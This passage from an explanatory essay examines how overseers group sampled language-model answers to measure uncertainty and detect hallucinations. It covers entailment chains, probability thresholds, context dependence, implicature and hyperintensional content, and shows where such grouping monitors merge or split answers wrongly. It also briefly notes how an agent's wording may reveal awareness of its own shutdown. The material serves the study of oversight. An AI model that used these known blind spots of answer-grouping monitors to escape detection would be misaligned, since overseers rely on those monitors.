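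Preferring A to B is a different judgement from saying that A and B mean the same, so these results don't measure how often grouping fails. But they do suggest that using a newer model doesn't guarantee transitive verdicts, and that an overseer should check long or contentious answers first.

### Inferences that are only probable

Chains can break even when the judge never makes a mistake, if the definition it applies is loose enough. When Ido Dagan and colleagues set up the first shared competition on textual entailment in 2005, they counted A as entailing B if a person reading A would typically infer that B is most likely true. This definition is sensible for ordinary language, where almost nothing follows with certainty. We can model it simply with conditional probability, so that A entails B if P(B | A), the probability of B given A, is at least some threshold t.

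If a match only has to hold in one direction, A matching B and B matching C guarantees nothing about whether A matches C. "Tweety is a penguin" makes "Tweety is a bird" certain, and "Tweety is a bird" makes "Tweety can fly" very likely, but "Tweety is a penguin" rules out "Tweety can fly". This can happen at any probability threshold below 1, because the example works however small a share of birds penguins are.

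Any test that lets two sentences match when only one entails the other has a related weakness, even if entailment is judged strictly. Under the looser check that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, "She was born in Vienna in 1920" and "She was born in Vienna in 1925" would both match "She was born in Vienna", although they contradict each other.

Mutual links do better because two statements that entail each other must be true in mostly the same cases. Suppose A and B entail each other at threshold t, and so do B and C. Let x = P(A | B), so x ≥ t.

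- C fails in at most a share 1 − t of the cases where B is true. So A and C are both true in at least a share x − (1 − t) of those cases.
- A and B are both true with probability x·P(B). Since P(B | A) is at least t, P(A) can be at most x·P(B)/t.

Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

P(C | A) ≥ t·(x − (1 − t))/x = t − t(1 − t)/x.

The right-hand side is smallest when x is at its minimum, t, where it equals 2t − 1. The same argument works from C to A. At a threshold of 0.9, two mutual links therefore guarantee only 0.8 for the third pair, which is too low to count as a match. The guarantee reaches the threshold only when t is 1, which is essentially the strict definition.

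These worst cases can occur. Suppose a parcel will arrive on one day, with every day equally likely, and consider the statements "It will arrive between the 1st and the 10th", "between the 2nd and the 11th" and "between the 3rd and the 12th". Neighbouring statements share nine of their ten days, so each has probability 0.9 given the other. The first and third share eight, so the probability is 0.8. Each further link lowers it by another 0.1, and the statement ten links along, "between the 11th and the 20th", contradicts the first. In general, a chain of k mutual links guarantees a probability of at least 1 − k(1 − t) between its two ends, and it guarantees nothing once that value reaches zero.

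At a threshold of 0.5, a chain of two matches can connect statements that contradict each other. "It will arrive on Monday or Tuesday" and "It will arrive on Tuesday or Wednesday" each have probability 0.5 given the other, so they match. "It will arrive on Tuesday or Wednesday" matches "It will arrive on Wednesday or Thursday" for the same reason. But the first and third statements can't both be true.

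Some overseers do use a threshold of 0.5. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a system for detecting hallucinations, puts two answers in the same group if an NLI model gives entailment a probability of at least 0.5 in both directions. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) asks a language model whether two answers are the same and merges them if "yes" gets at least half of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It compares each answer only with a representative of each group, and states that this assumes transitivity.

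But an NLI model's score need not be a conditional probability of this kind. The model is trained to predict the label an annotator chose, and its score can also fall because a text has an unusual form. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) reports an average score of 0.29 for pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", and 0.27 for a full sentence paired with the bare name. Anyone who knows the question would put the probability of one answer given the other close to 1.

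These low scores are evidence of false splits, so 2t − 1 is not a reliable way to predict how a particular NLI model will behave. The derivation does show that a judge with perfectly accurate probabilities would still break chains at any threshold below 1, so improving the judge can't solve the whole problem.

### Small differences that add up

A can also fail to match C without any explicit probabilities, when people ignore the small difference at each step. *Cognitive synonymy* (Berto and Hornischer, 2023) studies this in human thinkers. It calls two sentences cognitive synonyms for a person if they play the same role in that person's thinking, so that, for example, learning either would change the person's beliefs in the same way. Human annotators apply a similar idea when they judge whether two answers say the same thing.

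Berto and Hornischer's main example comes from a Monty Python sketch in which a customer complains, in many different phrases, that a parrot is dead. A listener may easily accept each phrase, such as "This parrot is no more", as equivalent to the one before it, yet hesitate over whether the first and last are equivalent. A more persuasive example, which they take from Bjerring and Schwarz, is a series of equations. Each is a trivial rearrangement of the one before, but it can take work to see that the last is equivalent to the first.

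The equations are all true in exactly the same situations, so a perfect strict judge would put them in one group, even though a reader stops seeing them as the same at some point in the chain. The five answers about drugs, by contrast, make slightly different claims at each step, and the last claims the opposite of the first. They are more like the old puzzle about baldness, which Berto and Hornischer also discuss, where losing one hair never seems to make someone bald but losing a hundred thousand does.

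If matching works like this, it is a kind of similarity, which is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. Why not accept that and group by similarity? Hannes Leitgeb proved in 2008 that such a relation can't have all the properties we would want. As Berto and Hornischer present the result, it concerns a language with "not", "and" and "or", and it starts from these assumptions:

- Every sentence is similar to itself, and if A is similar to B then B is similar to A.
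- A chain of similar sentences, perhaps a very long one, connects any two sentences.
- No logical truth is similar to a contradiction.
- Similarity survives combination. If A is similar to A′ and B to B′, then "not A" is similar to "not A′", "A and B" to "A′ and B′", and "A or B" to "A′ or B′".

Each of these assumptions looks reasonable, but they cannot all be true. The proof starts with a chain of sentences that runs from a logical truth to a contradiction, and repeatedly shortens it by replacing sentences with logically equivalent ones. Eventually only the two ends are left, so a logical truth is similar to a contradiction, which the third assumption forbids.

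One way to shorten the chain uses odd(X, Y, Z), the sentence that an odd number of X, Y and Z are true, which can be expressed with "not", "and" and "or". Suppose the chain begins A, B, C. A is similar to B, B to itself, and B to C, so by the last assumption odd(A, B, B) is similar to odd(B, B, C). The two Bs cancel, so odd(A, B, B) is logically equivalent to A, and odd(B, B, C) to C. A single link now connects an equivalent of A to an equivalent of C, where the original chain used two links. Replacing each later sentence D with odd(B, B, D) keeps the rest of the chain connected, and the process can be repeated.

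Leitgeb concluded that either the idea of similarity of meaning cannot work or our usual views about how meanings combine must change considerably. An overseer would most naturally drop the assumption about how meanings combine. This weakens methods that break long answers into single claims and match them claim by claim, because near-matches between the parts no longer ensure that the wholes match. However, the result concerns an entire language, and ten answers to a trivia question are unlikely to contain a chain from a logical truth to a contradiction.

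Berto and Hornischer also give three arguments that cognitive synonymy should be transitive after all. In one, synonyms are sentences that can replace each other in every allowed context without changing whether the larger sentence is true. If A and B can always replace each other, and so can B and C, then so can A and C. In another, synonyms are sentences from which a person would draw exactly the same conclusions. This relation is transitive even if the person's inferences are not.

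The third argument uses rules for everyday reasoning, where new information can overturn a conclusion:

- If B entails A and B entails C, then "B and A" entails C.
- If "A and B" entails C and A entails B, then A alone entails C.
- "B and A" entails whatever "A and B" entails, and the reverse.

Suppose A and B entail each other, and so do B and C. By the first rule "B and A" entails C, so "A and B" does too, and by the second rule A alone entails C. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that C entails A.

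This argument doesn't apply to the threshold model, which breaks the first rule. If we know the parcel will arrive between the 2nd and the 11th, "between the 3rd and the 12th" and "between the 1st and the 10th" each have probability 0.9. If we then learn that it will arrive between the 3rd and the 12th, the probability of "between the 1st and the 10th" falls to 8/9, just below the threshold.

Under the definitions based on replacement and on shared conclusions, transitivity can fail for a different reason. These definitions guarantee it only if the list of contexts or conclusions is the same for every pair of sentences, and Berto and Hornischer point out that the list might depend on which two sentences a person is comparing. In their formal model, A entails B for a person if B holds in every situation the person considers when supposing A (there is also a condition about subject matter).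 Synonymy is transitive in this model if two synonyms always lead the person to consider the same situations, and otherwise it can fail to be. Berto and Hornischer leave open whether to require this of synonyms.

They also conjecture that series like the parrot phrases seem to break because people notice only that each phrase entails the next and never check the reverse. One-way entailment isn't transitive even in the stricter version of the model. This may well explain the parrot phrases, but it can't explain a broken chain of mutual matches in software, which checks both directions every time.

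I think grouping answers depends most on having a fixed list of questions. If an overseer decides in advance which questions matter, and counts two answers as the same when they agree on all of them, then whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. This isn't guaranteed when a judge decides separately for each pair how much difference to tolerate.

This also helps explain why Kuhn and colleagues saw so little trouble. Most pairs of trivia answers, such as "Paris" and "London", have no intermediate answers between them, so the groups are far apart and the order hardly matters. Degrees of risk, confidence or urgency do have intermediate cases, as do recommendations with conditions. What Kuhn and colleagues observed is plausible for the questions they studied, but it gives little reason to expect the same for answers like those in the drug example.

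### Which rule makes which mistake

Merging by chain risks false merges, while comparing with a group's first member mainly risks false splits. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) describes the same trade-off in entity resolution, the task of working out which database records refer to the same person or thing. There, one false link in a chain can join unrelated groups, while comparing records only with a representative leaves some matching records separate.

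In the drug example, when the answers arrive in the order listed, the first-member rule separates answers 2 and 3, which the judge considers a match. The rule can also merge answers that don't match, as when answers 1 and 3 both join answer 2. This second error is limited, because any two members of a group are at most two links apart. On the probability model with a threshold of 0.9, each member has a probability of at least 0.8 given the other, whereas merging by chain guarantees no minimum probability.

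*Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) measured how badly merging by chain can perform, using F1, a score that is high only if most of the merged pairs belong together and most of the pairs that belong together have been merged. On a small, clean set of restaurant records, F1 was a perfect 1.0 with or without chains. On records of settlements, chains lowered it from 0.889 to 0.771, whereas checking every pair of groups before merging them raised it to 0.972. On two other datasets, chains lowered F1 from 0.540 to 0.000 and from 0.667 to 0.002, because common field values linked unrelated records into enormous groups. The study's rule of thumb is that chains are safe when more than 90% of the matcher's links are correct and produce giant groups when fewer than 50% are.

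The share of good links in Chejarla's audit of merged trivia answers is near the upper figure, at 87.5% to 92% depending on how one counts the debatable links. The comparison is rough because a database can hold many thousands of records, while an overseer usually groups about ten answers. Ten answers leave much less room for long chains, but three are enough to connect two that contradict each other.

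Overseers do merge answers through chains of matches. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) groups answers to questions about medical images by linking those that entail each other and then merging all connected answers. It adds a filter meant to keep opposites apart. In the drug example, such a filter might separate "They are safe" from "They are risky", but it would still have to cut the chain somewhere in the middle, and no cut is clearly right.

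The better rule depends on why the chain is broken. If all five answers mean the same thing and the judge missed some matches, merging by chain repairs the error, while comparing with the first member produces false splits. If the judge wrongly linked two separate groups, merging by chain combines them entirely because of that one mistake. If each step is a small but real difference, merging by chain hides how far apart the ends are, while comparing with the first member makes the boundary depend on the order of the samples. The judge's verdicts look the same in all three cases, so an overseer has to read the answers to tell which one applies.

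## How does context change whether two answers are the same?

Whether two answers mean the same thing can depend on their context as well as their words. "Yes" means one thing after "Did the backup finish?" and another after "Did you delete the backup?" Identical answers can therefore differ in meaning, and answers with no words in common can agree. A program that compares only the text of the answers ignores this context.

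### The question behind the answer

Kuhn and colleagues account for context by putting the question in front of each answer before they run the NLI model. "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers the question about France's capital, but as an answer to "Where did the two delegations meet?" it means that the delegations met in Paris.

The question also affects how much of a longer answer counts. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" once and, another time, adds that Paris is an iconic, romantic city with more than 2,000 years of history. Strict mutual entailment would count these as different answers, but Kaur and colleagues treat them as equivalent with respect to the question because both name the same capital.

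Their software takes the higher of the two entailment scores between a new answer and each member of a group, then averages these scores over the group. It compares the average with a score for opening a new group, 0.5/(0.5 + n), where n is the number of groups so far. A new answer needs an average above 0.33 to join a group when there is only one, but above 0.11 when there are four. The threshold is therefore lowest when the answers are already scattered, which is when an overseer most needs different answers kept apart. Even so, when GPT-4 judged which answers were correct, the method slightly outperformed that of Kuhn and colleagues, by 0.2 to 1.0 points on a measure of how accurate the remaining answers are as a system rejects the uncertain ones.

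A rule that accepts one-way entailment doesn't distinguish unimportant additions from important ones. Suppose a user asks for the usual dose of a drug, and the model answers "500 mg" in one sample and "500 mg, and it is safe with alcohol" in another. Both answers give the same dose, but the second adds a claim that could hurt someone. That addition matters to a person looking for dangerous advice, though a person checking doses can ignore it.

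### Speaker and time

Words such as "I" and "yesterday" refer to different things in different contexts. To explain how, the philosopher David Kaplan (1978), in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, distinguishes a word's character, the rule for using it, from its content, what it contributes on a particular occasion. The character of "I" is the rule, known to every competent speaker of English, that it refers to the speaker. Its content is the person speaking, so it changes when someone else speaks.

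Formally, a character is a function from contexts to contents. Kaplan represents the content of a sentence by the situations in which it is true (some philosophers would add its subject matter). When Kaplan said "I was insulted yesterday" on 21 April 1973, the content was roughly "David Kaplan is insulted on April 20, 1973". If someone else had said the sentence, or if Kaplan had repeated it a day later, its content would have been different, even if both statements were true.

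Suppose two agents are deleting a customer's data, one from the main database and the other from the backups, and each writes "I have already done it." "I" refers to different agents and "it" to different jobs, so the two claims are different. If one agent writes the sentence on Monday and again on Tuesday, it also makes two claims, and only the second is true if the agent did the work in between. A program that compares these sentences without their authors and dates will treat them as the same claim. It could also treat sentences with the same content as different, such as "I deleted the records today", written by agent 7 on Monday, and "Agent 7 deleted the records yesterday", written by another agent on Tuesday.

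The strict definition of entailment therefore has to apply to contents. Kaplan's example is "I am here now", which nobody can say falsely. Its content could still have been false, since Kaplan might have been working in his garden. If entailment meant only that B is true whenever someone could truthfully say A, then "I am here now" and "2 + 2 = 4" would entail each other. Agents' logs contain similar sentences, such as "I am running now". An agent can't write this falsely, but an overseer may still learn something from the fact that agent 7 was running at noon on Tuesday.

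One remedy is to replace the context-dependent words before comparing, as in Kaplan's restatement with a name and a date, but how well this works depends on the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* describes John Perry's distinction between automatic words, such as "I" and "tomorrow", and discretionary ones, such as "that" and "he". Public facts about the speaker and the day determine what the automatic words refer to, so a log that records authors and dates is enough to replace them. According to Perry, what the discretionary words refer to depends on the speaker's intentions. Other philosophers appeal to pointing gestures, whatever is most salient, or the structure of the conversation.

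In "Phil tickled Stanley. Liz poked him", for example, "him" refers to Stanley if Liz was joining in and to Phil if she was retaliating. An agent's "it" can be just as unclear, and a timestamp won't show what the word refers to.

Some theorists extend this kind of context dependence to tense and to words such as "can" and "might". If two agents write "The backup might be corrupted", each may mean that what it has seen doesn't rule out corruption, and they may have seen different things. "I can delete the files" may mean either that nothing prevents the deletion or that the agent's instructions permit it.

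Replacing "I" with a name can also remove evidence of what an agent knows about its own situation. An agent that writes "Agent 7 will be shut down tonight" may not have worked out that it is agent 7, whereas "I will be shut down tonight" suggests that it knows the statement is about itself. In agent 7's log, the two sentences have the same content but different characters. An overseer who wants this evidence should keep the original wording.

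### What an answer suggests

"Some tests passed" usually suggests that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. Paul Grice called such suggestions implicatures and explained them by what listeners expect of a cooperative speaker. A cooperative speaker who knew that every test had passed would normally say so. The speaker can cancel the suggestion without contradiction, as in "Some tests passed, and in fact all of them did." The suggestion also disappears if the listener knows that the test run is only half finished, because the speaker can't yet know whether the rest will pass.

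A model might describe one test run in three equally likely ways: "Some tests passed", "Some but not all tests passed" and "All tests passed". The entropy depends on whether the judge takes "some" to suggest "not all".

| How the judge compares answers | Groups | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, literal meaning only | three separate groups | 1.10 |
| Mutual entailment, suggestion included | "some" with "some but not all"; "all" alone | 0.64 |
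| One-way entailment, literal meaning only, "some" arriving first | all three together | 0 |

The last row uses the looser check that Farquhar and colleagues applied to biographies, and compares each answer with a group's first member. "All" and "some but not all" both entail "some", so both join the group that "some" started, and the overseer can't see that some of the model's answers mean success and others mean failure.

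Paloma Jeretic and colleagues tested in 2020 whether NLI models count suggestions of this kind. A BERT model trained on the ten-genre collection reliably treated "some" as entailing "not all", even though the collection seems to contain very few examples of that inference. The model learned only part of the other implied content they tested. An overseer who uses an NLI model may therefore be comparing implied meanings for some words and literal meanings for others.

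In 2022, Laura Ruis and colleagues reported a related test of general-purpose language models. A model had to work out that "I wore gloves", as a reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", means no. Most models did little better than chance, though those trained to follow instructions did much better. Current models probably find such cases easy, but a judge that recognizes an implied meaning may still ignore it when comparing two answers. A prompt that asks only whether one answer entails another doesn't specify whether implied meanings count, so the judge has to choose.

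People often count implied meaning when they report what someone said. In *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, Cappelen and Lepore (1997) describe a professor who is asked whether Alice passed her exam and replies, "I didn't fail any students." They think it is accurate to report that the professor said Alice passed, even though the reply would also be true if Alice hadn't taken the exam. They also discuss someone who leaves an awful talk and says sarcastically, "That was, like, really good." A fair report is that the speaker didn't like the talk much, and repeating the literal claim would misreport the remark. Annotators who judge meaning this way will treat as the same some answers that a literal judge would treat as different, and will treat a sarcastic remark as different from a sincere one in the same words.

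### Facts that nobody states

In another of Cappelen and Lepore's examples, someone asks the professor whether everyone passed, and the professor replies, "I passed Sally and Mathilda." If both people know that Sally and Mathilda are the only students, it is correct to report that the whole class passed. If the class has a third student, the two statements differ.

Instructions depend on unstated facts in the same way. "Restart the backup server" and "Restart server 7" are equivalent only while server 7 is the backup. Suppose half of an agent's sampled plans contain one instruction and half contain the other. The entropy should be zero if server 7 is the backup, but 0.69 if an engineer moved the backup to server 8 last night, because the plans then affect different machines. A strict judge with no information about the servers gives 0.69 in both cases, while a judge that relies on last week's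 server list gives zero in both.

The obvious solution is to give the judge the background facts, K. Statements A and B are then equivalent given K if K and A together entail B, and K and B together entail A. On the strict definition, adding facts to K can merge groups but never split them, because whatever follows from a set of statements also follows from a larger set. Leaving out a relevant fact therefore risks a false split, and including an outdated one risks a false merge.

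Including too much in K is also a mistake, even if all of it is true. If K contained every fact, any true statement would follow from K alone, so all true statements would be equivalent given K. Any false statement would contradict K, and a contradiction strictly entails everything, so all false statements would be equivalent too. The judge would sort the answers into a true group and a false group, whatever they were about. An overseer therefore has to choose which facts to supply, and the choice depends on what the comparison is for.

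### The purpose of the comparison

Whenever people report someone's words, they judge whether two speakers said the same thing. Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, analyses "Galileo said that the earth moves" as two utterances. The reporter says "The earth moves", and claims that this utterance and one of Galileo's make them "samesayers". Galileo spoke Italian, so the reporter's utterance and his needn't share any words. The reporter's words must be "the same in import here and now as his then and there". Samesaying relates utterances, each with its own speaker and time. Davidson does not define samesaying further.

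Davidson also argues that one utterance can have several correct reports that aren't synonymous. He imagines someone who says there's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then explains that it is roundish and wrinkled and that two or three of them, squeezed, make a good breakfast. Before long, it is better to report the person as talking about an orange. But no precise point separates someone with strange beliefs about hippopotami from someone who uses the word for oranges. Similarly, if a user and a model have spent an hour using "clean" to mean "delete permanently", a judge that reads only the last message will probably misunderstand it.

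Cappelen and Lepore show that the standard for a correct report of what someone said varies widely with the audience. A journalist can summarize a long speech on economic policy as "Clinton says he'll cut taxes", even if Clinton never used those words. If George says that John leaves for Berkeley next week, we can fairly tell someone who wants a lift to northern California that George said John was going there. The same report would be little use to someone who needs to know which city John will be in. Cappelen and Lepore conjecture that, for any word in any utterance, there is a true report of the utterance that uses neither the word nor a translation of it.

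The standard can also be stricter than mutual entailment. Suppose Benson tells a class that a fortnight is two weeks, and someone asks what Benson taught. "Benson said that two weeks are two weeks" is a bad answer, although "a fortnight is two weeks" and "two weeks are two weeks" are true in exactly the same situations.

Two replies defend a closer link between what a sentence means and what a speaker says. *Semantic theory and indirect speech* (*Mind and Language*, 1998) argues that these examples don't refute a narrower principle about what someone literally says when speaking literally. *What is meant by 'what is said'?* argues that the link is plausible if "saying" has a roughly Gricean sense. Cappelen and Lepore had already considered restricting the claim to literal speech. They answer that asking whether someone "literally" said something can be a way of asking for their exact words,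 and that anyone who refines the notion further has developed a theory about which features of an utterance to ignore.

An overseer can adopt such a theory without settling the philosophical dispute, but has to write the theory down. If annotators are told only to mark answers that "mean the same", each may imagine a different purpose and apply a different standard.

Nelson Goodman doubted that any two expressions are exactly alike in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that his 1949 paper on likeness of meaning starts from the idea that two terms mean the same if they apply to the same things. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, so on this test alone they would be synonyms. Goodman therefore compares longer expressions that contain the terms. "Unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture" apply to different pictures, so "unicorn" and "centaur"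 differ in meaning.

This stricter test separates every pair of different terms. Even "bachelor" and "unmarried man" fail it, because "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description and not an unmarried-man-description. One objection is that the test amounts to quoting the words, and any two different words differ when quoted. Goodman accepted the test's result and concluded that likeness of meaning comes in degrees, with two terms being more alike if only uninteresting compounds distinguish them.

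Which compounds are interesting depends on the purpose. Someone checking a population register can treat "bachelor" and "unmarried man" as the same, but someone editing for tone may need to distinguish them. A fixed list of compounds would sort terms into clean groups, just as a fixed list of questions does for whole answers. But an overseer with a different purpose needs a different list and may get different groups, so no single grouping of a model's outputs suits every overseer.

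### When a fixed setting is enough

Defenders of mutual entailment can reply that overseers usually hold the context constant. Kuhn and colleagues sample all their answers from one model in response to one question, so "I" and "today" refer to the same speaker and day in every answer. Kaplan's logic likewise evaluates an argument's premises and conclusion in a single context. The purpose of the comparison is constant too, because everyone wants to know whether the answers agree on the question.

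This defence mostly works for short factual questions. It may also explain why, in the test with 131 open-ended questions, an NLI model that wasn't given the question grouped answers about as well as a language model that was. The question was the same for all the answers, so leaving it out made little difference to which of them matched.

When the task is fixed, it can also provide a better test of sameness than entailment. A function call is a structured command that a model writes to operate other software, such as one to compute a triangle's area from its base and height. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested how well uncertainty scores predict wrong calls. In one comparison, they sampled ten calls per request from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and computed semantic entropy after grouping the calls in two ways.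 Grouping by entailment with DeBERTa gave an AUROC of 0.60, while grouping only identical strings gave 0.75.

Ye and colleagues say the gap arises because entailment is "the wrong equivalence relation for structured outputs". Two calls are the same if they invoke the same functions with equivalent arguments, whether or not a reader could infer one text from the other. They caution that the comparison used one model and one data split, and they present it as a diagnostic result, not a full evaluation.

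A simpler explanation may be that DeBERTa, which learned entailment from ordinary sentences, handles code-like text poorly. The experiment can't show whether entailment is the wrong relation to test or DeBERTa is too weak at detecting it. A stronger model that used the function's documentation to work out what each call would do might group the calls correctly using entailment.

Ye and colleagues then grouped calls by their parsed structure, which ignores the order of named arguments. Averaged over eight models, this raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03 over exact matching on eight of ten data splits. This method still can't account for every background fact. One function in their benchmark takes an optional unit of measure, with "units" as the default. A call that omits the unit does the same thing as one that spells out the default, but comparing the listed arguments would presumably separate them.

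The defence is weaker when an overseer compares outputs from different settings. Kuhn and colleagues advise care in comparing very different models and contexts. "I can't browse the web" is a different claim for each model, and may be true of one and false of another. Methods that pool answers from several models need to replace "I" with the model's name before grouping such statements.

Long dialogues cause a harder problem. Putting the whole conversation before each answer would show what "it" refers to and what any private vocabulary means. But a conversation, unlike a question, usually asserts many things. If the user has already said that the server is in Dublin and runs Linux, the conversation alone entails both "It is in Dublin" and "It runs Linux". A strict judge that reads the conversation before each answer would find that the two answers entail each other and merge them. The overseer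 would have to let the judge use the conversation to interpret the answers without also using it as a premise.

When an agent acts over many steps, its runs may have no shared context to supply. Suppose an overseer runs the same agent ten times on a task that involves moving files. By the twentieth step, the disks differ between runs. "Delete the old copy" is sensible if the agent has verified the new copy, but destructive if the transfer failed. Comparing structured calls doesn't solve this, because the same command with the same arguments has different consequences in the two cases. The main tests by Ye and colleagues used single-turn tasks, in which such differences can't build up.

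An overseer can give the possible next actions the same context by saving the state of a run and sampling several actions from that point. Comparing whole runs is harder, because the description of each run has to include the state of the disk, and someone has to decide in advance which parts of that state matter.

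## Can two statements entail each other and still say different things?

Two statements can entail each other and still seem to say different things, even when the context is fixed and the judge never makes a mistake. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both true in every possible situation, so on the strict definition each entails the other. But only the second is about triangles, so "2 + 2 = 4" doesn't answer a question about triangles.

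The strict definition comes from a theory of content based on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be or could have been. On this theory, the content of a statement is the set of worlds where it is true, so the content of "Snow is white" is the set of all worlds where snow is white. A entails B if every world in A's set is also in B's. Two statements that entail each other therefore have the same set of worlds as their content, so a finer test could not find any difference in content between them.

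Timothy Williamson, who defends this theory, points out in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that it quickly found uses in logic, linguistics, computer science and economics, and that it fits the mathematics of probability. Anyone who rejects it because of a few odd pairs of sentences needs a replacement.

### Pairs that possible worlds cannot separate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021, revised January 2026) collects many such pairs. "If Rome is in Italy, Rome is in Italy" is trivial. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Its proof took over 130 pages, as Berto notes in *Hyperintensionality and Overfitting*. Both statements are true in every world, so the theory gives them the same content. It also gives the same content to "Rome is and is not in Italy"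 and "2 + 3 = 6", because neither is true in any world.

Suppose an overseer asks a model ten times for an interesting theorem and gets ten different correct ones. A perfect strict judge would put all ten in one group, so the entropy would be zero instead of 2.30 nats, as if the model had given the same theorem ten times.

The problem also affects statements that could have been false. "Snow is white" and "It is true that snow is white" are true in exactly the same worlds, but according to the encyclopedia, only the second seems to be about a proposition. Adding an irrelevant logical truth to a statement has a similar effect. "The server is down" is true in the same worlds as "The server is down, and the backups are either intact or not intact", but only the second mentions the backups.

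Names produce a more worrying pair. Suppose your neighbour Mike is Jack the Ripper. If both names just stand for that man, "Mike is Jack the Ripper" is true in every world where "Mike is Mike" is true, because nobody could be someone other than himself. Yet you learn nothing from being told that Mike is Mike, while learning that he is Jack the Ripper could save your life.

A hyperintensional difference is a difference between two statements that are true in exactly the same possible situations. Max Cresswell introduced the word "hyperintensional" in 1975 for places in a sentence where replacing a statement with a logically equivalent one can change whether the whole sentence is true. Philosophers now also apply it to statements that are equivalent by mathematical or metaphysical necessity. The gap in "Ann believes that …" seems to be such a place, because Ann may believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without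 believing Fermat's theorem, though both are necessarily true.

Robert Stalnaker argued that someone who seems not to know a necessary truth actually doesn't realize which content the sentence expresses. That may be true of a person who doesn't know the word "equiangular", but it fits less well with a mathematician who wonders whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The mathematician understands every word and is unsure only whether the statement is true.

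### Exact truthmakers

Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics replaces whole worlds with states, such as Franz's napping, which are parts of worlds. An exact truthmaker for a statement is a state that makes it true and contains nothing irrelevant. Franz's napping is an exact truthmaker for "Franz is napping". The larger state of Franz's napping while Daniel plays backgammon also guarantees that the statement is true, but it isn't an exact truthmaker because the backgammon is irrelevant.

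Each statement also has falsemakers, the states that make it false. Three rules extend the account to longer statements:

- A state makes "A or B" true if it makes A true or makes B true. It makes "A or B" false if it combines a falsemaker of A with a falsemaker of B.
- A state makes "A and B" true if it combines a truthmaker of A with a truthmaker of B. It makes "A and B" false if it makes A false or makes B false.
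- A state makes "not A" true if it makes A false, and the reverse.

*Hyperintensionality* (Fine 2026), the transcript of a debate between Fine and Williamson at Oxford in March 2026, applies these ideas to a boy called Johnny. In the example, p is "Johnny is having ice cream" and q is "Johnny is having chocolate". The statements p and "p, or p and q" are true in the same situations. If p is true, then so is "p, or p and q", because its first half is true. If "p, or p and q" is true, then either p is true or both p and q are, and p is true either way.

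Their truthmakers differ, however. Let i be the state of Johnny's having ice cream and c the state of his having chocolate.

- p has one truthmaker, i.
- "p and q" has one truthmaker, the combined state i + c.
- "p, or p and q" therefore has two, i and i + c.

The combined state i + c isn't an exact truthmaker of p, because the chocolate is irrelevant to whether Johnny is having ice cream. The falsemakers also differ, since p has only one, the lack of ice cream, whereas "p, or p and q" has a second, the lack of ice cream combined with the lack of chocolate. Fine uses the difference in truthmakers to explain why permission to have ice cream doesn't include permission to add chocolate.

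### Truth conditions plus subject matter

Berto keeps the possible worlds and adds subject matter, also called topic. The content of a statement is then the set of worlds where it is true, together with what it is about. Two statements say the same thing if they match on both. Statement A says at least as much as statement B if A entails B and A's topic includes B's.

On this account, "not", "and" and "or" add no topic. "Grass is not green" is about the same thing as "Grass is green", and "Carlos is short and handsome" and "Carlos is short or handsome" are both about Carlos's height and looks.

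The rules fit many ordinary judgements. If Aisha says that Midori is tall and thin, she has said that Midori is tall. If she says only that Midori is tall, she hasn't said that Midori is tall or a footballer. That follows from what she said, but football is a new topic. The rules also separate p from "p, or p and q" when q introduces a new topic, even though the two statements entail each other.

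Stephen Yablo, building on an idea of David Lewis, derives topics from possible worlds. For example, the topic of how many stars there are groups together the worlds with the same number of stars. This makes topics precise, but it can't separate "Hobbes squared the circle" from "Daniel Nolan squared the circle", because both are impossible and so there are no worlds to divide. Berto's account can separate them because it assigns topics directly, but Igor Douven objects that it gives no guidance on when two simple sentences share a topic. An overseer who adopted it would have to supply that guidance.

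The two accounts agree in most cases but not all. Let p be "The test failed" and q be "The log recorded the failure". The statements "p, or p and q" and "p, or p and not q" are true in the same worlds and about the same things, so Berto's account treats them as the same. But their truthmakers differ, because the first statement's include a recorded failure and the second's include an unrecorded one.

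| Pair of statements | Possible worlds | Truth conditions plus topic | Exact truthmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's windy and rainy"; "It's rainy and windy" | same | same | same |
| "2 + 2 = 4"; "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" | same | different | different |
| p; "p, or p and q" | same | different | different |
| "p, or p and q"; "p, or p and not q" | same | same | different |

Neither account easily separates "Mike is Mike" from "Mike is Jack the Ripper", since both statements seem to be about Mike and a fact about Mike makes both true. To tell them apart, we have to look at how the names present him. Kaplan's distinction between character and content suggests one way to do this, though extending it from words like "I" to names is controversial.

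Both accounts draw finer distinctions than the strict test, but they keep one of its advantages: having the same set of truthmakers is a transitive relation, and so is having the same worlds and the same topic. They therefore avoid a problem with loose matching, where A can match B and B can match C even though A doesn't match C.

### Williamson's objection

Williamson thinks all these distinctions rest on bad data. In the debate with Fine, he discusses an argument based on an idea from Aristotle. "The statement that grass is green is true because grass is green" sounds correct, while "Grass is green because the statement that grass is green is true" sounds backwards. If both judgements are right, "grass is green" and "the statement that grass is green is true" must differ in a way that affects whether a "because" sentence is true, even though they are true in the same worlds.

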